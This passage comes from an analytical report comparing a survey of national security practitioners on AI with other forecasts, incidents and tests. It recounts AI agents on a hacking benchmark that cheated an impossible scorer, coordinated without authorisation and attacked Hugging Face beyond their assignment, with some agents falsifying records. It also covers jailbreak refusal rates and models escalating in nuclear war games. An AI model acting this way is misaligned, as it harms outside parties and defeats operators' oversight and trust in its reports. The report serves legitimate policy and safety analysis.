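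Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding the federally funded research centers as assessors, since they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. The proposal is sensible because the centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, although another round of assessment would take time.

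The government also relies on industry for some of the tests. In October, the AI company Scale published a benchmark to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models, the first from its partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Using an outside company's test is better than having a developer grade its own model, but the agencies still need chemists who can tell whether the questions measure anything dangerous.

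#### Influence over policy

The evidence that companies control policy is mixed. In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Soon afterwards he met the companies' leaders and announced a new "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Both events suggest that the companies have influence, but presidents also meet the leaders of many industries they regulate.

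The government has also acted against developers' commercial interests by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the decision on Anthropic's models resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. The testing center seems to have examined the model days before it went offline but had only a peripheral role in the decision.

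This case exposes a weakness in the respondents' argument that the government should be able to verify companies' claims. They assumed officials would act on what they learned, but here the government had a testing body and other people's influence seems to have counted for more. Hiring more testers would not fix that unless the law or the president required officials to consider the results.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the center's senior officials will move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, which could bring the center's work closer to these decisions. Some hope the move will bring the center prominence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Publishing more of the results would make such interference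 easier to detect.

### Warning signs and who would act on them

Respondents who worried about losing control often described a gradual process. One feared that officials would not fully understand what they had handed over to AI, which backup procedures it had "silently eliminated", and which human skills had faded. An office might discover the problem only when its AI system failed and nobody remembered how to do the work.

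Others expected clear signals but thought nobody would be ready to act on them. Before a government can act on a warning, it has to settle who must report what, which signs are serious enough to justify a response, and who can order a system shut down. Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that an agent has been creating passwords for itself. If the company has no duty to report this and no official has the authority to act, people outside the company may never learn of it.

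The government has some parts of such a process. NIST lists practices the center recommends to prepare for and respond to incidents during AI training and evaluation. The June order lets officials examine some models before release, but only for cyber capabilities and with the developer's consent. The export controls on Anthropic's models show that the government can act forcefully, but they came from a contest among advisers rather than an agreed procedure. The respondents who said a process was missing were therefore largely right, though they may have been few.

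Some dissenters thought a true loss of control was improbable, or argued that people can manage systems that have no will of their own. An agent without a will can still do harm, for instance by following a badly written instruction too literally, so this argument does not remove the need for a procedure.

One respondent predicted that safety would "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development and deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology echoed that comment in the headline of its press release, "Safety Takes a Back Seat", although the full sample was almost evenly divided between safety and speed.

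### What slows military adoption

When asked what would help or hinder the US military in adopting AI, respondents most often mentioned the value of a workforce that understands the technology's uses and limits, and the shortage of such people in government. One predicted that the military with the "highest learning rate" would do best even if its AI were slightly worse.

Many others thought data was the bigger problem. Military data sits in separate systems that often can't exchange it, and classification rules complicate sharing. A model meant to predict which trucks will break down, for example, needs repair records, mileage and stocks of spare parts. If three offices hold these in incompatible formats, even an excellent model will predict badly.

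In about a quarter of the answers on constraints, respondents blamed slow and outdated procurement. A large group also blamed the institution's culture, which one respondent said "confuses caution with control". Several emphasized leadership, including leaders' willingness to reorganize and accept some failed experiments.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call data "the binding technical constraint" and bureaucracy "the binding constraint on adoption". A binding constraint is the one that limits progress until it is removed, and it can differ from project to project. Faster procurement would help an office that has clean data and is waiting for a contract. The office with the truck records would get its model sooner, but the model would still be useless. Respondents named all of these obstacles in their written answers, but the answers don't establish which one delays the most projects.

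The call to tolerate failure makes sense for exercises and routine office work, where a mistake teaches people something and does little harm. This holds even though the call seems to conflict with respondents' concerns about reliability.

### Hopes for intelligence, medicine and science

Respondents were most enthusiastic about intelligence analysis. "An analyst today drowns in volume", one wrote, and most answers described AI as a way to process far more data than people can. They also hoped it would find connections across scattered sources, make use of open-source material that nobody has time to read, and give earlier warning of attacks. Respondents disagreed about how far to trust the results. Some expected AI to combine sources in ways beyond human ability, while others insisted an analyst would always have to check its work.

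More than half of the respondents who wrote about what AI could offer humanity named health, including cures for most diseases and cancer treatments designed for each patient. About 30 named faster science, which was about a third of those who answered, so there were probably about 90 answers in total. Over a quarter hoped for material abundance or less work, and a smaller group hoped for better education, such as individual tutoring. Skeptics doubted that the benefits would reach everyone or worried about displaced workers.

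The survey report's summary of these hopes describes preventing conflict as the dominant theme and states that no theme has a majority, but the next page reports that more than half named health. The summary probably belongs to a different question, about national security. It also attributes the disagreement among respondents to their professional backgrounds but gives no breakdown by profession.

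### The launch event and the October meeting

IST presented the results at an online event in early September, with a keynote by Jim Mitre of RAND and a panel of authors and contributors. Mauro records that FLI's Hamza Chaudhry recommended trusted access to AI tools for poorly funded cyber defenders, detailed government talks with China, and a search for measures the president could take without new laws.

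Chaudhry's agenda for the talks covered cyber, CBRN weapons, defense against biological threats, and AI in military and nuclear systems. He saw an opening three weeks away, when the US Treasury secretary was to meet Chinese officials to prepare for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The survey moderately supports this recommendation, since most respondents favored arms control but fewer were confident in international coordination.

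Chaudhry recommended using existing presidential powers because Congress is slow. The June executive order shows how quickly a president can set up a testing process, but a president can also undo such measures quickly. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends protecting the testing center's mission from political turnover and having Congress increase its funding. Because the center lost two directors in one year, the risk of turnover is a strong argument for putting the center into law, even if executive action comes first.

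None of the three recommendations directly addresses independent testing, which is central to Reiner and Shanahan's advice in the foreword. They want testing capacity inside and outside government, and would put resources into it rather than into the race for more capable models.

Verma and Karlen describe an October meeting where experts from industry, government and the research community examined the survey results and tried to work out what to do next. At the meeting, people who build and study AI could respond to the practitioners' views.

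## Other surveys of experts and the public

The respondents' median date for human-level AI, 2032, is far earlier than the date a panel of AI experts gave in the same weeks. The two groups are much closer on the risk of catastrophe, and foreign policy experts share the respondents' low opinion of how well governments are keeping up. Few of these surveys covered quite the same events, though, so differences in their wording account for some of the apparent agreement and disagreement.

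### When human-level AI arrives

The most useful comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, together with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026, which overlaps with the first days of the IST survey.

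Panelists considered a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

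The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. Including that chance, the probability of agreement is about 20 percent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). These estimates are rough because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. By contrast, 80 percent of IST's respondents had a best guess of 2035 or earlier.

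The panel's definition is harder to satisfy than IST's. For example, a system could match professionals in 2032 but stay too expensive until 2036, and skeptical panelists might then take a few more years to agree that it counts. Differences in question wording have shifted such forecasts by much more. Grace and co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the median date was 2047 for a question about all tasks and 2116 for one about fully automating all occupations. Those answers are too old to show what researchers think now, but the 69-year gap is a reason not to treat any one date as a group's settled view.

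A survey with a definition close to IST's suggests that forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in November and December 2025. Fifty-eight percent expected AI "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task" by 2036. IST respondents whose best guess was 2035 or earlier should also expect this by 2036, so the comparable IST figure is at least 22 points higher. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview between the two surveys. But the Atlantic Council's respondents came from 72 countries and worked on world affairs in general, while nearly all of IST's had worked on AI policy.

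Recent progress gives modest support to the earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Less than three weeks later, the evaluator METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours, close to what the experts had expected by December. Software is only one field, so this error doesn't prove that the experts' forecast for all office work is 18 years too late.

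### The claim that forecasters agree

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines "sit close to the professional forecasting community's predictions". They cite a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus and a model from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. The Metaculus question is about a much easier achievement than human-level AI, and the model's first milestone is about programming.

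Metaculus counts a single AI system as "weakly general" if it can pass a basic Turing test (a typed conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), do well on a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. In June 2026 the median forecast for such a system was June 2028, and later that year it was September 2027. Both are about four years or more before the practitioners' date of 2032.

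Metaculus has a second question, on a "general" system, that fits the survey's definition better. Its conditions include a longer Turing test and assembling a model car. The median in the second half of 2026 was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which also criticizes the definition, gives the February median as 2033. The survey's 2032 lies between the two medians, so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would have had a reasonable case if they had cited this question instead.

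The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives a simple way to estimate when this will arrive. The method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. One forecaster puts *u* at 2 today, the doubling time at five months, and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20. On these estimates, *u* − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

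That is close to the mid-2028 median the same forecaster had reached in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A colleague is more cautious and gives a 60 percent chance by January 2030. An AI that replaces programmers could still be weak in other fields, so these dates are compatible with human-level AI in 2032. The project separately forecasts when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that forecast is closer to IST's question about an AGI-like system. All the project's dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. IST's question, as reported, did not include that condition.

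| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IST respondents | Human-level AI in all domains | 2032 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes four fairly easy tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes harder tests, including a physical one | November 2030 |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, simple model | AI can replace a company's programmers | Spring 2028 |
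| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats most professionals at non-physical work, at a reasonable price | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The survey's dates therefore resemble those of some forecasters who expect fast progress, but not those of forecasters as a whole. Superforecasters have the strongest claim to be called professional forecasters, and their median is 15 years later. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues should have cited that panel when they made the claim, especially since two of them work for the institute that runs it.

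### How likely a catastrophe is

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would, within a five-year period, cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive. Panelists gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and remains a capable assistant. In the other, it progresses so rapidly that it matches or surpasses the best humans. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the institute's results, and the table shows them alongside other estimates.

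| Group | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST respondents | More than 10 million deaths | 2050 | 1 to under 5 percent for most |
| Panel experts, slow progress | More than a tenth of humanity dies | 2050 | 1 percent |
| Panel experts, rapid progress | More than a tenth of humanity dies | 2050 | 5 percent |
| Panel experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62 percent |
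| MIT-led study | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable social harm | Late 2030 | At least 10 percent for each of 18 risks |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 80 times IST's threshold. Any event that large would also count as a catastrophe in the IST survey, so the experts' probability for IST's event must be at least as high as the figures shown. The practitioners expect human-level AI sooner than the experts do, in the early 2030s, which is closer to the rapid scenario. The median expert puts the risk of the far larger disaster at 5 percent in that scenario, while most practitioners put the risk of the smaller one below 5 percent.

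However, the 1 percent estimate may not describe a world in which AI progresses slowly. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), written about an earlier round, argues that even the slowest scenario offered to the panel involves AGI, or something close to it, by 2030. If that is right, the panel has no estimate for a future in which AI stalls.

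*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, produced much higher estimates than the practitioners', and for a much nearer date. It surveyed 272 international AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts rated risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. They estimated a 21 percent chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks alone if organizations and governments took no new measures, and a 12 percent chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

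Wording explains most of the gap between this estimate and the practitioners'. In the MIT-led study, a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if no one died. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five such years would exceed that amount. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths had produced estimates of a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance by 2030. Experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, which they may consider more serious than outsiders do.

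The two groups agree more closely on the top risk. When experts in the MIT-led study each chose three top concerns from 24 risks, 27 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk and about twice the 12.5 percent each would get if the choices were spread evenly. Adversarial misuse, which covers much the same ground, led IST's list with 72 percent. The percentages differ so much partly because the MIT-led study spread the choices across 24 narrow options. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the MIT-led study to support their respondents' worries about information warfare. Tkeshelashvili is also one of its listed authors, many of whom served on the panel, though one person among 272 can't have changed the result much.

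### Whether governments are ready

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organization, ran a survey from 30 April 2026, the day IST's survey opened, to 16 June. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from CFR members and partner institutes abroad. More than 80 percent expected international rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI.

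Respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, judged how well institutions "in different countries" will have kept up by 2035. Brandt and Segal nevertheless present the 5 percent as a judgment about the present and set it beside a March 2026 poll in which 74 percent of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. A respondent could think US regulators are coping today and still be pessimistic about institutions in 2035.

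The Council on Foreign Relations overstated a second result. Its *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published on 30 July, reported that more than 70 percent called a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. But respondents had rated how much each of several events would affect governance if it happened. More than 70 percent also thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent.

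Even with these corrections, the CFR results agree with IST's. The practitioners named slow response as the main gap in defending against AI threats, and almost none of the nuclear specialists thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems. The two surveys asked different questions at nearly the same time, so their agreement is moderately strong evidence of a shared view. It isn't independent confirmation that governments are failing, because 84 percent of the CFR respondents who gave their location were in North America and the two samples may share some people.

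The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts saw a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models. The panel's question did not cover this case because the models were already out, but the government's action suggests that a government can intervene suddenly without a coherent system of rules. Experts in the MIT-led study said that responsibility for reducing the risks should fall mainly on developers and governments, but they did not say who was ready to take it on.

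### Where the public stands

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), commissioned by the information technology think tank ITIF, polled 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In the poll, 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, while 56 percent of IST's respondents chose a similar red line. The shares were closer on mass surveillance, which 54 percent of the public called too dangerous and for which 52 percent of practitioners wanted a red line.

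The format of the questions may explain part of the 23-point gap on lethal force. Endorsing a single principle is easier than selecting it from a list of possible prohibitions. Practitioners may also have had automatic missile defense in mind.

Public opinion on these weapons also depends on what rivals do. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a Gallup survey in which 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When the question assumed that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. IST's list of red lines, as reported, did not mention rivals, so it is unclear whether its 56 percent would fall if rivals were mentioned.

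The public shares the practitioners' concern about hostile use. In the Gallup survey, 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. But Americans were less worried than experts about AI causing serious harm in general. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public put the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35 percent, while experts put it at 62 percent.

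Morning Consult also asked whether AI companies should be able to set limits on military use, which IST did not ask. Fifty-three percent said companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 percent said they should have to give the military full access. These opinions may not be firm, since 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

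### Whether the survey was the first

When the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced the project in October 2025, it said only that there was "limited empirical research" on the subject. By the launch, IST was making the stronger claim that this was the first unclassified survey of national security practitioners, and FLI's Hamza Chaudhry called it "first-of-its-kind" in IST's press release.

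The claim to be the first unclassified survey is wrong if taken literally. In 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar of international relations, published findings from a survey that asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who are national security practitioners, about their trust in AI-enabled weapons. The survey report's own claim, that its authors knew of no public data of this kind, is more defensible because trust in weapons is a much narrower subject than the one IST covered.

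Surveys of related groups are also either older than the IST survey or about as recent. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers. The strategists surveyed by the Atlantic Council included people in government, and CFR published its results five weeks before IST did. But only about 28 of the CFR respondents who described their jobs, or 12 percent, worked for a national government, while the IST survey included about 97 current and former US officials.

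IST's most original contribution was asking people both to estimate the risk of catastrophe and to name the highest risk they would accept, which none of the other surveys described here did. IST also put detailed questions to people who know nuclear command systems, who could answer them better than a general panel of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions, so IST could easily have included that panel's definition of AGI next to its own, which would have shown how much of the 18-year gap between the medians comes from the wording.

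## Tests and incidents that bear on the respondents' judgments

The respondents were right that AI could act outside human control, if doing so for a few days counts. Reports of cyberattacks in late 2026 support their view that AI makes attacks faster and more common without creating new kinds of attack, but a test of the newest models suggests that this may soon change. The evidence on biological weapons and on people's trust in faulty AI advice is more limited and much less conclusive.

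### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

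Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had not intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them too. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents' attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and grew out of their efforts to learn how the scorer worked.

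They were also well organized. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues contrast a real adversary with a "confused" model chasing a benchmark score, and ask whether badly written test instructions could explain incidents like this one. Impossible tasks clearly contributed, but confusion is not a full explanation, because the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

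The 700 attackers were at most 3.5 percent of the agents OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But most agents never found the message board, and the vast majority of those using it on the afternoon of 11 July joined the attack.

This attack began four days before the survey closed, so Tkeshelashvili's statement that the summer's incidents all happened afterward is incorrect. However, respondents could not yet have known about the attack.

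#### Whether it counts as losing control

The incident fits the survey report's wording, "AI operating outside human control", because the agents' communication was unsanctioned and the attack on another company lasted for days. It does not fit the press release's stricter wording, "no way to regain it", because activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of 13 July.

METR could not explain why so many agents stopped at once early on 12 July. If an operator noticed the attack and shut them down, human control worked, but late; if their runs reached a preset limit, the attack faded without anyone regaining control. Either way, the incident fits the most popular answer among the cyber specialists, that regaining control depends on implementation. The separation between OpenAI's agents failed, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications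 by the agents, which could mislead an operator who relies on such records to decide when to step in.

METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. These pressures would more likely soften the account than exaggerate it. The investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

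The attack was real, but it happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given some of them impossible tasks and run them in huge numbers. One of the models was an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. An agent that books travel or sorts invoices has fewer reasons to break into anything. Still, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite similar incidents disclosed that summer by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a press report of a Chinese model escaping its test environment.

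The incident therefore supports the judgment that AI may escape human control for a time, but it doesn't show whether people could lose control permanently. It would also make a repeat of the survey question hard to interpret. If half of the respondents had a brief escape in mind when they answered, they should now put the probability near 100 percent, and the median would rise well above 33 percent even if nobody had changed their mind about permanent loss.

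### More attacks on familiar weaknesses

The cyber specialists mostly expected AI to make attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, and worried less about novel techniques. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, has reached much the same conclusion. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors but not to change their goals fundamentally.

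*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the agency had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running software that security professionals use for authorized break-in tests with cheap open models, or with better models they accessed through illegal resellers. The agency added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". One of the survey's respondents had predicted much the same.

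Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had launched the annual review. At that point experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements can both be true, because victims often report attacks late and a rise in AI-assisted attacks is not the same as a rise in the exploitation of new flaws.

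AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in attacks overall. If criminals made 100 attacks in August, 10 of them with AI, and 100 in October, 40 of them with AI, AI-assisted attacks would have quadrupled while the total stayed the same. The November warning, as reported, includes no figures that would rule this out. It is good evidence that attackers have adopted AI and use it to exploit old weaknesses, but weaker evidence of how many extra attacks have resulted.

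The agency's and the respondents' judgments are not fully independent either. In June, while the survey was open, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber offense and defense within months. Some of the specialists may have had that warning in mind.

Defenders were using AI too. Horne said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. This fits the specialists' expectation of great gains in defense.

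### A hardened network with no planted way in

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy, working with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design.

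Earlier cyber ranges had a weak path built in for a model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover a route that the range's designers had not intended. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| OpenAI model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
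|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Twelve successes in 12 attempts is strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below 78 percent, a perfect score would have less than a 5 percent chance (0.78 to the power of 12 is about 0.05). But all the runs were on the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

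#### What is new about it

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Finding a flaw in a particular system is not a new class of attack, but the result weakens a reassuring implication of the specialists' view. If AI only exploits neglected weaknesses, an organization that keeps its systems in order is fairly safe. The models got into Zero Energy even though it followed many of the recommended practices.

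The evidence supports the specialists' ratings of particular risks better than it supports their general view. Ninety percent had rated AI-assisted discovery and weaponization of software flaws a critical or high risk, and the institute observed activity close to this.

The NCSC also changed its emphasis, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as the institute's results and a week after stressing how familiar the autumn's attacks were. Both messages are reasonable, because criminals were using cheap open models, while the institute had tested some of the most capable models in existence. The respondents' judgment describes the attacks of autumn 2026 well, but whether it will describe those of 2027 depends largely on how soon criminals get models as good as GPT-6.2 Astra.

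#### How the test differed from a real attack

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three differences. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse.

The lack of a security team is the most serious of these limitations for judging whether AI favors attackers. The median attack took 15 hours, which gives an alert defender time to notice something odd and disconnect a machine, and defenders can use AI to watch for intrusions. Because no one was defending, the test cannot confirm the view of the 57 percent of specialists who expected attackers to gain more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point instead to a February 2026 survey by the security company Darktrace, in which 96 percent of more than 1,500 security leaders agreed that AI makes defenders faster.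 That survey also records opinions, and Darktrace sells AI-based defenses.

Safeguards also help, but they don't block every harmful request. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten different jailbreaks would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. The real odds are probably lower, since similar jailbreaks tend to fail together and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. A long attack also needs many answers from the model. The safeguards might offer no protection against someone who stole the model itself.

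A second set of tests suggests the progress is real but uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a benchmark that uses real software and hardware.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. The zeros in the last row are more informative, because a model that solved a hardened network in every run it finished still failed every challenge at the top level of another test.

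### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

A third of the chemical and biological specialists thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapon development, while skeptics doubted that it helped much with the practical work. A laboratory trial can directly test how much AI helps with that work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and co-authors in 2026, reports a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent). Each group had about 77 people.

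The trial provides no evidence that the AI of mid-2025 turned novices into capable virologists, but so few people in either group succeeded that even a large effect would have been hard to detect. If AI had doubled the true success rate from 5 to 10 percent, the expected difference would have been only about four people. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers later estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.6 (a large advantage).

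Conditions outside the trial could raise or lower the risk. A real group could recruit someone with training, take longer and try again after failing, all of which would raise its chances with or without AI. But it would also have to get materials without attracting attention, then store and spread the result. A bigger problem with applying the trial to the survey is that respondents answered about a year later, after developers had released more capable models.

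The trial is evidence against the view that AI had already made a large difference by 2025. It cannot show whether AI had done so by mid-2026, or whether it would within two to three years, as another 37 percent of the specialists expected. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants, including some with basic laboratory training, would come closer to answering these questions.

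### Trust in faulty advice

The nuclear specialists ranked two dangers equally: that AI would give faulty or ambiguous recommendations, and that people under time pressure would accept them. Assessing these dangers requires different kinds of evidence because the second concerns human behavior rather than the performance of AI systems.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment on people. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft and could revise their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most.

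This supports the specialists' concern about automation bias. A short introductory course could move an officer from distrust to overconfidence, so training needs to cover how these systems fail. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Warning officers train for years and follow procedures, which may protect them, but they also face far more pressure, which may weaken that protection. The experiment did not compare rushed and unhurried decisions, so it cannot show how much time pressure adds to the bias.

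Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. One model was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily when there was a deadline.

These results are a good reason not to take a language model's advice in a nuclear crisis. The effect of the deadline is especially worrying because real crises have deadlines too. But the results are weak evidence about what a real system would recommend. No real cities were at stake in the simulations, and a game with a winner may reward boldness. Governments could also design and test an advisory system for caution. No humans took part, so the simulations cannot show whether a president or a general would have followed the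 advice.

METR's investigation is a small, real example of the pressure to rely on AI. With over a thousand very long transcripts and little time, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They knew about this weakness and disclosed it, and they worked for weeks, whereas an officer judging a missile warning would have minutes.

The experiments support each half of the specialists' fear separately, but none has tested both together. A direct test would give trained officers a mix of correct and faulty AI warnings, allow some of them two minutes and others twenty, and compare how often each group accepted the faulty ones. Giving only some of the officers the original sensor data would also show whether it helps them catch mistakes.

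### What changed after 15 July

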